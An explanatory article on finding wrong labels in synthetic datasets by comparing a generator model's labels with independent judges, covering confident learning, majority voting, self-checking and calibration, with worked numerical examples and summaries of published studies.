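# Using disagreement between a generator model and independent judges to find wrong labels in synthetic data

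## How synthetic labels arise and how they go wrong

A labelled dataset pairs each item, such as an exam question, a product review or a search query, with a label treated as correct. Developers use this data to train and test models. People used to supply both the items and the labels. Language models now often write both, which makes large datasets cheap to produce, but some of the labels are wrong. *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 300 datasets tagged as synthetic on the sharing platform Hugging Face in June 2024. The survey lists incorrect labels among the known faults of synthetic data, and the problem gets worse when the items are long, complex or specialised.

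A wrong label in a training set pushes a model towards the wrong answer. In a test set it turns a correct answer into a recorded mistake. Somebody could read every item to find such labels, but at the sizes now common that is rarely affordable. A cheaper check has a model label each item a second time and then looks only at the items on which the two labels differ. (Confident learning, a statistical method that starts from a classifier's predicted probabilities, serves the same purpose.)

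The *generator* is the model or pipeline that writes an item and assigns its first label, the *synthetic label*. A *judge* is a model that labels the item again without seeing the synthetic label. If the two labels differ, the item gets a *flag*, which marks its label as suspect and in need of review. The difference is a *same-model disagreement* if the generator also acts as the judge, and a *cross-model disagreement* if one or more other models do. A *label error* is a synthetic label that no defensible reading of the item and the labelling rules supports. This definition is deliberately narrow because some items are *ambiguous*, meaning that the rules leave more than one label defensible. *Adjudication* is a human expert's decision on a disputed label.

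Two rates describe how well a check works. *Precision of flags* is the share of flagged items whose label is wrong, and *recall of flags* is the share of all wrong labels that get flagged. Suppose 50 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and disagreement with a judge flags 100 labels, 40 of which are wrong. Precision is then 40% and recall is 80%. The ten unflagged wrong labels are cases of *false agreement*, in which the generator and judge give the same wrong label.

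### Text written to fit a label

Pipelines commonly pick the label first and then ask the generator for text to match. Long and colleagues describe this as an early strategy for classification data that developers chose mainly to keep the classes balanced. The typical fault is that the text doesn't match the label. Suppose the prompt asks for a student's comment that is negative about workload, and the generator writes, "The problem sets were long, but I never felt behind and would happily take on the same load again." The dataset would still label the comment negative, even though the student is happy with the workload.

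This can happen often. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had a small model, GPT-5 nano, write 10,000 course reviews. Each prompt named one to three aspects of the course, drawn from a list of 20, with a sentiment for each. GPT-5.2, told to be strict, then checked 250 of the reviews against their 501 declared labels. It found the declared aspect in the text for 77% of the labels, but the declared sentiment for only 42%. Aperstein and Apartsin call the 42% a lower bound, since a strict checker also rejects labels whose sentiment is understated in the text. A more lenient checker, run over the whole corpus, found support for an average of 58% of the declared sentiments in each review. Both checkers could see the declared labels, so neither was a judge in the sense above.

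Synthetic search queries can go wrong when the generator omits or alters a constraint it was given. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), generators wrote e-commerce queries to express given sets of search constraints, and parsers then tried to recover the constraints from the text. All 30 parser runs failed on 927 of 9,000 queries. A manual audit within those failures found 25 queries that didn't match their constraints. Fifteen left something out, typically the sort order or the search radius. Nine altered a value, and five of those reversed a direction. The last contained an ambiguous number. The 10% failure rate is not the rate of wrong labels, because all the parsers can fail on a query that expresses its constraints faithfully but in an unusual way.

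### A question with its answer key

In exam-style datasets, the generator usually writes the item first and then the answer key, and the key can be wrong even when the item is sound. Suppose a generator writes, "A shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and later raises it by 25%. What does the coat cost now?" It offers 75, 80, 85 and 100 euros and marks 80 as correct. The reduced price is 60 euros, and raising it by 25% adds 15 euros, so the correct answer is 75.

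*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to write medical multiple-choice questions with answer keys, then had the same model answer each question eight times. On 7.7% of the 180,725 items, none of the eight answers matched the model's own key. Most of this same-model disagreement was very stable. On 6.3% of all items, every recorded answer was the same letter, different from the key. Cross-model disagreement was measured with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from a different family, which missed the key on 7.2% of the same items.

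The 7.7% figure does not measure the share of wrong keys. On 194,496 public questions with keys from human sources, gpt-oss-120b missed 8.4%, slightly more than it missed with its own keys. Some of those human keys are surely wrong too, but some of the questions are probably too hard for the model. The test is also lenient, because the pipeline drops an item only if all eight attempts miss. A wrong key that the model matches even once stays in the training data.

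### The majority answer as label

A third arrangement starts without an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Test-time reinforcement learning uses this method to train a model on unlabelled questions, rewarding the attempts that match the majority answer. In *RISE* (2026), a model also writes the questions. A questioner produces a question about an image, a solver's majority answer becomes the label, and a supervisor checks that answer before it enters the training data. The supervisor shares its weights with the solver, which avoids the need for another model, but as a result it may miss errors that the solver makes consistently.

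Majority voting can produce wrong labels when the model has a stable misconception. Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a driver who covers a road at 30 km/h and returns along it at 60 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h, because the slow leg takes twice as long. If the model answers 45 in twelve of sixteen attempts, 45 becomes the label. More attempts make this kind of error more likely. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one otherwise, the wrong answer wins a vote of five attempts about 84% of the time and a vote of fifteen about 95% of the time.

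*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the majority answer was wrong on sets of mathematics problems, and found that the share rose sharply with difficulty. Training then makes the problem worse, because each round rewards the popular wrong answer and raises its share of the next vote. To counter this, a verifier turns each attempt into a short program, runs it, and gives extra votes to attempts whose answer the program confirms. With Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy from 36.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 88.4% to 89.5% on the easier MATH-500. All the models tested had between one and four billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to larger ones.

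Another remedy is to withhold the label when the vote is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if its share of the vote passes a threshold and it leads the runner-up by a set margin. This should remove labels that narrowly win a scattered vote, but not those produced by a misconception that leads the model to the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt.

Voting can also fail by producing no label. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) took 9,218 problems on which no answer from Qwen3-4B won more than three quarters of eight attempts. On 28% of them, no answer reached half. A simple probability calculation shows why this is most likely on long problems. Suppose a problem has *k* steps, the generator gets each step right with probability at most *p*, independently of the others, and two attempts reach the same final answer only if they agree at every step. Two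 attempts then match with probability at most *p*^*k*, and the chance that any two of *K* attempts match is at most *K*(*K* − 1)/2 times that. With 50 steps, *p* at 0.9 and eight attempts, the bound is about 14%. The derivation assumes that the generator is right more often than wrong at every step, which isn't true when it has a misconception.

### What a disagreement can mean

When the synthetic label is A and a judge answers B, the label may be wrong, the judge may be wrong, both may be wrong, or the item may allow both answers. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and how likely each one is depends on the judge's competence on that particular item. If the judge nearly always gets such questions right, the disagreement suggests a wrong label or an ambiguous item. If such questions are too difficult for the judge, the disagreement is mostly evidence that the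 item is hard, and the label may be correct.

Judges make such mistakes often enough to matter. Aperstein and Apartsin tested their audit on real, human-labelled student reviews, mixing the original labels with deliberately corrupted versions. The audit rejected 89% of labels with a reversed sentiment and 87% of labels for aspects not in the text, but it also rejected 31% of the correct labels.

A checker's precision depends on how many labels are wrong to begin with. Suppose a checker catches 88% of wrong labels and also rejects 31% of right ones. In a set of 1,000 labels of which 100 are wrong, it flags 88 wrong labels and 279 right ones, for a precision of 24%. If 500 of the 1,000 were wrong, its precision would be 74%. A checker that works well on a poor dataset can therefore give reviewers mostly false alarms on a good one.

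In the medical pipeline, one clinician audited 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected ten. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored the same items against a set of clinical criteria, flagged nine of the ten, along with 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. If rejected items stand in for wrong labels, its recall is 90% and its precision 35%. Gemma-4-31B, given the same task, flagged eight of the rejected items and eleven of the accepted ones, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 42%. These figures are rough because they rest on ten rejections by a single clinician. Both models were worse at identifying what was wrong with an item than at flagging it, and each found only three of the six factual errors the clinician had marked. The clinician's most frequent complaint was that the question was ambiguous, which applied to ten of the 60 items.

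### From human labels to automatic references

The first large datasets of this kind relied on people to assign the labels. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They showed GPT-3 five existing examples with the same label and a similar pattern of reasoning, and asked for a new one. They treated the new example as unlabelled rather than giving it the label of the five. Two crowdworkers then reviewed each of 118,724 examples, and each worker could assign a label, revise the text or discard the example.

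The results justified that caution. The pipeline had kept equal numbers of examples for each intended label, but only 15% of the 107,885 examples in the final dataset are labelled "contradiction". If the discarded examples were spread evenly across the three classes, at least 18% of the remaining examples must have received a different label from the intended one. The true share is higher if some label changes offset each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that contradictions were hard for GPT-3 to imitate because most of its training text was coherent.

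Human workers sometimes disagreed about the correct label, however. One premise stated that violent crime had fallen by "almost half", and the hypothesis stated that it had not fallen by half. One worker chose entailment and the other chose contradiction. When two of the paper's authors separately relabelled 80 examples on which workers had disagreed, they agreed with each other only 49% of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that many of these disagreements came from real ambiguity, which a third opinion would not resolve.

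In the same year, Perez and colleagues published their model-written evaluations, which are sets of questions that test the behaviour of language models. A model wrote both the questions and their labels. This was cheaper than paying people to review the labels. Generating the WANLI examples cost $678, while the human review comes to roughly $28,500 at 12 cents per annotation and two annotations per example.

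Since then the human share has shrunk further, and models have taken over much of the checking. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built a training corpus of 533,888 examples, of which a clinician audited 60. Some pipelines now check labels during generation. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026), a workflow with verification steps produced examples that matched their intended labels substantially more often than those from plain prompting. Another model, fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, scored the examples, so the result shows better agreement with that model and is only indirect evidence of better labels.

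Unchecked reference answers can contain many errors, as a benchmark of questions about hospital records shows. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) contains 400 questions about 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records. An automatic text-processing pipeline produced the reference answers, and a physician made 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician, then audited a sample and rated 44% of 241 records fully correct, 29.5% outright wrong, and 19.5% in need of revision.

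Those figures come from an audit by one reviewer, who had also designed the benchmark and the system under test. The 241 records cover only 120 questions, because each question appeared with the answers of two systems, so most references were rated twice. Questions about negation were also underrepresented, making up more than a quarter of the benchmark but only ten of the audited records. Weighting each category by its true size raises the defect rate only from 44% to about 46%. Two outside physicians who reviewed a 100-item subset judged even more of the references defective, at 61% and 64%.

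The errors were systematic. The pipeline took "history of" a disease to mean that the disease had resolved, but clinicians often use the phrase for chronic conditions, and 57% of the audited references on patients' past conditions were wrong. The pipeline also confused orders given in hospital with medication at discharge on questions about what had changed between admissions, and none of the 31 audited references for those questions was fully correct. These errors affected the scores. An automatic keyword scorer marked 97 answers as wrong that Stinard judged right, and 63% of those false failures traced back to a bad reference.

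## Scoring labels with confident learning and other error-detection methods

Machine-learning researchers were searching datasets for wrong labels long before language models began generating labels. They usually had no existing model that could do the task well enough to serve as a judge, so they trained a classifier on the suspect dataset itself and looked for labels to which it gave a low probability. The better methods also rank the suspect items for review and estimate how many labels are wrong.

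### Votes among classifiers

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl divided a dataset into parts, trained several kinds of classifier on all the parts but one, and used each classifier to label the remaining part. They repeated this for every part, so each item received one prediction from each kind of classifier. A majority filter removes an item if more than half of the predictions differ from its label, and a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

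The consensus filter has higher precision than the majority filter but lower recall. Suppose three classifiers each independently disagree with a wrong label 80% of the time and with a right label 10% of the time. In a set of 1,000 labels of which 50 are wrong, the consensus filter flags about 26 wrong labels and one right one, while the majority filter flags about 45 wrong labels and 27 right ones. Real classifiers trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so voting helps less in practice than in this example.

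Later projects varied the set of models and the rule for identifying suspect labels. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) describes one that ranked the items of a relation-extraction dataset by how many of 49 models disagreed with the label, and another that flagged a sentiment label only if all three models disagreed with it.

### Confident learning, step by step

A vote counts uncertain and confident predictions equally, whereas confident learning uses the classifier's predicted probabilities. It estimates how many items of each true class carry each label, then picks out the items whose labels are most likely to be wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described the method in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as the software package cleanlab.

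The first step is to get *out-of-sample* probabilities, which come from a classifier that has not trained on the item it scores. A classifier that has trained on a wrong label may have memorised it. Northcutt and colleagues therefore split the image datasets into four parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other three.

In this example, a classifier scores eight messages, four labelled harmful and four labelled benign. It gives the messages labelled harmful probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 of being harmful, and the messages labelled benign probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.1 of being benign. With only two classes, the probability of the other class is one minus the figure given.

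The second step sets each class's threshold to the average probability of that class among the items with that label. The threshold is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65 for harmful and (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.6 + 0.1)/4 = 0.625 for benign.

The third step builds a table of counts called the *confident joint*. An item counts as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts as a member of the most probable of those classes, and if it reaches none, it stays out of the table. Three of the four messages labelled harmful count as harmful. The fourth counts as benign because its probability of being benign is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.625. Among the messages labelled benign, two count as benign. The one with a 0.1 probability of being benign counts as harmful because its probability of being harmful is 0.9. The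 one with a 0.6 probability of being benign reaches neither threshold, so it stays out of the table.

| Given label | Counted as harmful | Counted as benign | Not counted | Harmful after rescaling | Benign after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (4 items) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Benign (4 items) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The fourth step rescales each row to sum to the number of items with that label. This treats the uncounted items as if they split between the classes in the same proportions as the counted ones. One of the three counted benign labels looks wrong, so the estimate for all four is 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33 wrong labels. Adding the one suspect harmful label gives about 2.3 wrong labels out of 8, or 29%.

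The last step is to choose which items to remove or review. The default rule selects every item whose counted class differs from its label, which here means the messages at 0.2 and 0.1. A second rule selects the estimated number of wrong labels from each class, starting with the items whose own label has the lowest probability. A third does the same for each pair of classes, but ranks items by the rival class's probability minus the label's. A fourth selects only the items that both the second and third rules select. Northcutt and colleagues also tested a baseline that selects any item whose most probable class differs from its label, without using the thresholds. In the example, all five rules select the same two messages if 1.33 is rounded down to 1.

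The thresholds matter when the classifier is more confident about one class than another. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for benign and 0.4 for harmful, and a message labelled benign has probabilities of 0.55 for benign and 0.45 for harmful. The baseline keeps the label because benign is the more probable class. Confident learning counts the message as harmful because 0.45 is above the harmful threshold, while 0.55 is below the benign one.

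Northcutt and colleagues proved that the default rule flags every wrong label and no correct ones under three conditions. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the item's true class. Items of each class must receive that class's label more often than items of any other class do. The classifier's probabilities may be inaccurate, as long as each one stays on the correct side of its threshold.

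They then tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed some of the labels at random with probabilities that depended on the class, so the errors satisfied the method's main assumption. With 20% of the labels wrong, the default rule had a recall of 86–88% and a precision of 67–70%. With 40% wrong, recall was 84–91% and precision 77–78%.

In a random sample of 500 flagged photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with real labels, only 58% had any labelling problem. That figure includes images that show several objects or belong to overlapping classes. The confident joint was useful for finding those overlaps. Its largest off-diagonal entry was 645 images labelled "projectile" but counted as "missile", and it also revealed that the class "maillot" was listed twice. A large off-diagonal entry in a synthetic dataset may likewise mean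 that the labelling rules fail to separate two classes.

### Flaggers and scorers

Klie and colleagues divide error-detection methods into *flaggers*, which mark each label as correct or wrong, and *scorers*, which rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong. Confident learning's default rule is a flagger. The classifier's probability for the given label is a scorer, so somebody has to decide how far down the ranking to review. They measured flaggers by F1, which combines precision and recall, and scorers by average precision, which is high when wrong labels rank near the top.

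Earlier papers had mostly tried one method on one new dataset. Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 methods and ran them on nine English datasets for classifying texts, tagging words and labelling phrases. In three datasets, they replaced about 5% of the labels at random. The other six had real errors, found through manual correction or disagreement between annotators.

Random errors were often far easier to find than real ones. The best scorers reached an average precision of 0.98 on travel queries with random errors, but only 0.35 on film reviews with real errors and 0.19 on CoNLL-2003, a set of news articles with labelled names.

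The simplest method did best overall. It trains a classifier by cross-validation, uses it as the judge, and flags every item whose predicted label differs from the given one. The harmonic mean of its F1 scores across the nine datasets was 0.49, compared with 0.45 for a vote among different models and 0.39 for confident learning. Confident learning beat it on only one dataset, a part-of-speech dataset with random errors, by 0.80 to 0.69.

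In a closer look at CoNLL-2003, 165 of 293 errors were hard, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the methods found them. About three quarters of the hard ones were inconsistencies, such as sports teams labelled sometimes as places and sometimes as organisations. Plain disagreement found all the easy clear-cut errors and 82% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The inconsistencies were so common that a classifier trained on the data learned them as normal usage. A generator that makes the same mistake on every item of a certain kind causes the same problem. For example, a classifier trained on the output of the hospital-records pipeline that read "history of" as "resolved" would learn to read the phrase that way too.

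When Klie and colleagues trained and scored on the same items instead of using cross-validation, the recall of plain disagreement fell by 64 percentage points on one set of film reviews and by 82 on another.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on the task and ranked unseen items simply by *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the item's label. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. On film reviews, the area under the precision-recall curve (similar to average precision) was 0.58 for one model, 0.60 for an average of three, and 0.24 for confident learning. On Amazon product reviews, the corresponding figures were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.31.

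Most of that gain came from the better model. The confident-learning results used a much simpler classifier. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the probabilities of their own three models, the ranking hardly changed. On tweets with 5% of the word labels wrong, the score was 0.68 with or without confident learning. Across 13 language models, those with lower loss on the task were better at finding errors.

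The measured precision of confident learning's flags depends on what counts as a wrong label. In their check, five crowdworkers judged each of 1,310 flagged film reviews. At least three workers upheld the original label for 59% of the reviews and agreed on a replacement for only 14%. No label won a majority for the other 27%. Precision was therefore 41% if every label without majority support counts as wrong, but 14% if only those with an agreed replacement do. Among 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews, the two figures were 51% and 36%.

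### Reading the model during and after training

Those studies date from 2019 to 2022, and newer comparisons have looked more closely at when to use the classifier's outputs. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested detectors in 17 settings with image or tabular data. Each detector flagged as many items as there were wrong labels and was scored by the share of wrong labels it missed. Precision equals recall under this rule, so a detector that misses 30% of the wrong labels has a precision of 70%.

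No detector was best on every dataset, but one was near the top on all of them. It averages the classifier's probabilities over all passes through the training data, then scores each item by how much the probability of the most likely other class exceeds that of the given label. The table shows the share of wrong labels missed on the four datasets with real errors. Two are versions of CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from crowdworkers, and the other two have labels from the web.

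| Dataset | Share of labels wrong | Averaged margin | Plain disagreement | Confident joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 9% | 23% | 30% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28% | 33% | 42% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 35% | 44% | 66% |

The fixed budget puts the confident joint at a disadvantage, because the method produces a list of its own length and has to fill any remaining places at random. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the budget set to the length of that list. The averaged margin still did better, missing 40% of the wrong labels on Food-101N, compared with 68% for the confident joint.

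The averaged margin can work without cross-validation, even though it scores items that the classifier is training on, because it averages over the whole of training. A network usually learns the common patterns first and memorises the exceptions later, so the average includes predictions from before the network fitted the wrong labels. When Klie and colleagues found that recall fell without cross-validation, they were scoring with finished models. They also tested methods that follow a model during training, and these did as well as the cross-validated ones or better.

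Sometimes only the finished model is available. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) look for signs of wrong labels that remain after the model has memorised them. For each item, they compute the gradient, the list of changes that one more training step on that item would make to the network's parameters. As the network fits a label, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the label. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels that factor and leaves a pattern showing where in the network the changes would fall.

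The audit compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class. It then swaps the item's label for that of the closest other class, recomputes the pattern, and flags the item if the new label fits better than the old one. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 39.4% of the sampled items were mislabeled. After 40 passes through the data, the network's predictions differed from only 0.6% of the labels, while the audit flagged 28.9%.

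The audit was more precise than confident learning but found a smaller share of the wrong labels. Averaged over 11 noisy settings, 94% of its flags were right, compared with 85% for confident learning. It flagged 74% as many items as there were wrong labels, compared with 93% for confident learning. Confident learning needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes in total, and the audit took 14 seconds.

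Li and colleagues also give an identity that applies to any check. If a share *r* of the labels is wrong, and the flags have recall *R* and precision *P*, the share of items flagged is *r* × *R*/*P*. In the earlier example, the check flagged 100 of 1,000 items, but only 50 labels were wrong. The share flagged equals the error rate only when precision and recall are equal, so you can't work out how many labels are wrong from the disagreement rate alone.

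### Calibration, and judges in place of trained classifiers

Methods that use a classifier's probabilities depend on how well it is calibrated. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the items it labels with 0.8 confidence. Many classifiers are not, and they are often underconfident on rare classes. A detector that looks for low probabilities then flags correct labels because their class is rare.

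*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a set of text messages, about 90% of which are legitimate. Without calibration, the five most suspect messages were all labeled "spam", and three of them were correctly labeled. With calibration, the top five included two spam messages mislabeled as legitimate.

They tested four detectors on 19 datasets of text or tables, calibrating the probabilities in two standard ways. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to actual accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. After removing the most suspect items, they trained a new classifier and measured its loss on clean test data. Calibration improved the result on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector and the calibration method. Sometimes the gain was large, as on Yelp reviews, where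 one detector without calibration gave a loss of 0.54, no better than leaving all the wrong labels in. Calibration reduced the loss to 0.31–0.32, about what perfect filtering achieved.

Klie and colleagues had found less benefit from calibration, with a statistically significant gain in only two of twelve combinations of method and task. However, they counted the errors found, while Chibane and colleagues measured how useful the remaining data was for training, which drops sharply if a filter removes a rare class. Calibration is easy to try in either case, since a few dozen labelled items were enough to produce a benefit.

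A language-model judge can replace the trained classifier in any scoring method that needs only a probability for each label. The judge has not trained on the suspect labels, so it cannot memorise them and needs no cross-validation. It also cannot learn the generator's habitual mistakes from the dataset, though it may make the same mistakes for other reasons. A trained classifier learns the dataset's conventions from thousands of examples, but the judge has only the labelling rules in its prompt, so some of its disagreements with the labels will come from interpreting those rules differently.

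Language models often state a confidence well above their accuracy, and their confidence may vary little between right and wrong answers. This can severely affect confident learning, which relies on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. For example, suppose a judge labels 1,000 correctly labeled items, split equally between two classes, and gets 900 right. It is certain about 750 items, all correctly, and gives a confidence of 0.6 on the other 250, of which it gets 150 right. The threshold for each class is then 0.88. The judge's confidence in its 100 wrong answers is below that, so confident learning correctly estimates that no labels are wrong.

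Now suppose that the judge gives a confidence of 0.95 on every item. The thresholds are then 0.86, and the judge's confidence exceeds them on all 100 of its mistakes, so the method counts 10% of the labels as wrong. Calibration would lower each confidence to 0.9 to match the judge's accuracy, but it wouldn't fix the problem, because the thresholds would also fall, to 0.82. The method can exclude the mistakes only if the judge is less confident on them than on the items it gets right.

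If a judge returns only a label, every probability is 0 or 1, and the confident joint becomes a table of the judge's labels against the generator's. Confident learning then adds nothing to plain disagreement unless confidence comes from another source, such as repeated answers or the votes of a panel of judges.

### When errors depend on the item

The proof behind confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A harmful message would then be equally likely to get the label "benign" whether it was a blatant threat or a veiled one. This assumption is unlikely to hold for synthetic labels. In the mathematics problems that Liao and colleagues studied, for instance, majority answers were wrong much more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

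To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that each of two classes has 100 labels, 80 on clear items and 20 on borderline ones, and that 10 labels in each class are wrong. On clear items, a judge gives the true class a probability of 0.95. On borderline items, it gives 0.6 to one of the two classes, and that class is the true one 60% of the time.

If the errors fall evenly, eight of the ten wrong labels in each class are on clear items. The threshold is about 0.79, so the method counts only the 80 clear items, eight of which have the wrong label. Rescaling from 80 to 100 gives the correct estimate of ten wrong labels, and the default rule flags eight of them. If all ten errors are on borderline items, the threshold is 0.86. Every clear item is then counted under its given label and no borderline item reaches the threshold, so the estimate is zero. Rescaling fails here because it assumes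 that the uncounted items have the same error rate as the counted ones.

In that second case, plain disagreement would still flag about six of the ten wrong labels in each class, along with about four of the ten right labels on borderline items. The precision is 60% because the judge's probabilities carry little information about such items, and no scoring rule can extract more from them.

In experiments, human errors were also harder to detect than random ones. Chong and colleagues compared random errors with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final label. The random errors had clearly higher losses than correct labels, even when the error probabilities depended on the class, but the losses of the human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Pickler and colleagues, the averaged margin missed 6% of the wrong labels when half of all labels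 were wrong at random, and 13% with the worst human labels, of which 40% were wrong.

Li and colleagues found the pattern within single datasets. In a dataset with 100 classes arranged in groups, their audit caught 54% of the human errors that confused classes from different groups, but 28% of those that confused classes in the same group. In another dataset, it caught 39% of the wrong labels on images that at least 90% of annotators had classified correctly, and 11–18% of those on the other images.

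Errors of this kind can also go unnoticed in test scores. Chong and colleagues trained models on tweets with crowdworkers' majority labels, about 20% of which differed from the experts' labels. The selected model scored 89.3% against the crowd's labels but 82.0% against the experts'. It had learned the crowd's mistakes, which counted as correct answers when the test set contained the same mistakes. A low error estimate from confident learning is therefore weak evidence that a synthetic dataset is clean. Adjudicating a random sample that includes unflagged items gives a more direct estimate of the error rate.

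## Asking the generator to check its own labels

The generator itself is the easiest judge to set up, because the pipeline already has access to it and nobody has to test a second model. Developers ask it to check its labels in three main ways.

*Relabelling* means asking the generator to label its own item again, in a new conversation that hides the original label and reasoning. It can expose slips, such as an answer key that gives B when the generator's reasoning reached C. It can also expose text that does not match its intended label, such as a cheerful review labelled "negative", because the generator now sees only the review and cannot copy the label from the original prompt.

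*Verification* means showing the model an item with its label and asking whether the label is right. It suits free-form answers, where relabelling may produce the same answer in different words. But the label can sway the model's verdict, and a model that tends to approve whatever it sees will miss mistakes that relabelling would catch.

In *repeated sampling*, the model answers the same question many times. The share of attempts that give the most common answer is the model's *self-consistency*. A low share means the answer is unstable, and the label depended on which attempt the pipeline happened to keep.

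A wrong label that comes from a stable misconception passes all three checks. Suppose a generator has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and writes a true-or-false question about it with "true" labeled as correct. It will answer "true" in a new conversation, approve the label when asked about it, and answer "true" every time if asked twenty times.

Extra attempts make the flags more precise but don't find errors caused by a misconception. For example, a model might be right in 90% of its attempts on each of 900 true-or-false items, but in only 10% on each of another 100 because of a misconception. If each synthetic label is one attempt, 90 labels are wrong in each group, or 180 in all. Asking the model once more and flagging disagreements flags 90 of the wrong labels and 90 right ones, so precision and recall are both 50%. Precision must be 50% here because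 the label and the new answer come from the same distribution, which makes a wrong label with a right answer exactly as likely as the reverse.

Now compare each label with the majority of 15 new attempts. That majority is almost always right in the large group and almost always wrong in the small one. The check flags all 90 wrong labels in the large group and the ten right labels in the small one. Precision rises to 90%, but recall stays at 50%. (In practice a generator often writes its key under different conditions from a fresh answer, for instance with a source text in front of it, so the symmetry is only approximate.)

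### Generator-validator consistency

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of measuring how well a model's verdicts match its own output. The work started from an inconsistency in ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The paper defines *generator-validator consistency* as the percentage of cases in which the model's verdict on its own output fits what the prompt asked it to produce.

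A model that approves everything would score 100% on a naive version of this test. Li and colleagues prevented this by adding randomness. In some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, then asked it which kind the answer was. In others, the model had to pick its own answer from a pair shown in random order. A model that ignores the content would score about 50% on both kinds of task.

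GPT-4 averaged 76% over five tasks. It reached 95% on factual questions and 94% on rewriting text in a given style, but only 76% on addition and subtraction. On a puzzle that involves changing one number in an equation to reach a target total, it scored 62%, not far above chance. The generator's verdicts are therefore much more reliable on some kinds of item than on others.

Consistent answers were also correct somewhat more often, scoring 10% higher than inconsistent ones on the factual questions. Li and colleagues trained the open model Alpaca-30B on only its own consistent answers for three rounds. Average consistency rose from 65% to 94%, and accuracy improved on most tasks in the first round. After that, accuracy could fall while consistency rose. On the equation puzzle, consistency went from 82% after the first round to 97% after the third, while the share of correct solutions fell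 from 63% to 48%.

A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how strongly the model favors that verdict. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores across a range of right and wrong candidate answers. The first was the log-odds that the model would produce the answer, and the second was the log-odds that it would say "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 for naming the category a thing belongs to and 0.58 for finding synonyms in context. The model's most likely word for completing "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

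All three models in that study had two or three billion parameters, so the size of the gap may be different for larger models. The log-odds could still help rank labels for review.

### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, examined whether more consistent models are also more reliable, which matters when choosing a model for a pipeline that checks its own work. They ran 12 tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, the model took a benchmark question, named the concept behind it (Bayes' rule, for example), wrote something to a given specification, and then judged whether it met the specification. The data cover 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances.

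In some tests the model listed examples or attributes of a concept, and in others it wrote a sound or flawed rationale. In one test, which closely resembles checking a synthetic exam item, the model edited a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to solve the edited question.

The scores correct for chance, so guessing would give 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. On a test with two outcomes, 80% agreement becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The highest average score across the models was 0.91, for listing attributes that a concept does not have. The lowest was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, for one of the tests on rationales. Models also differed widely on the same test. On "none of the above", Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

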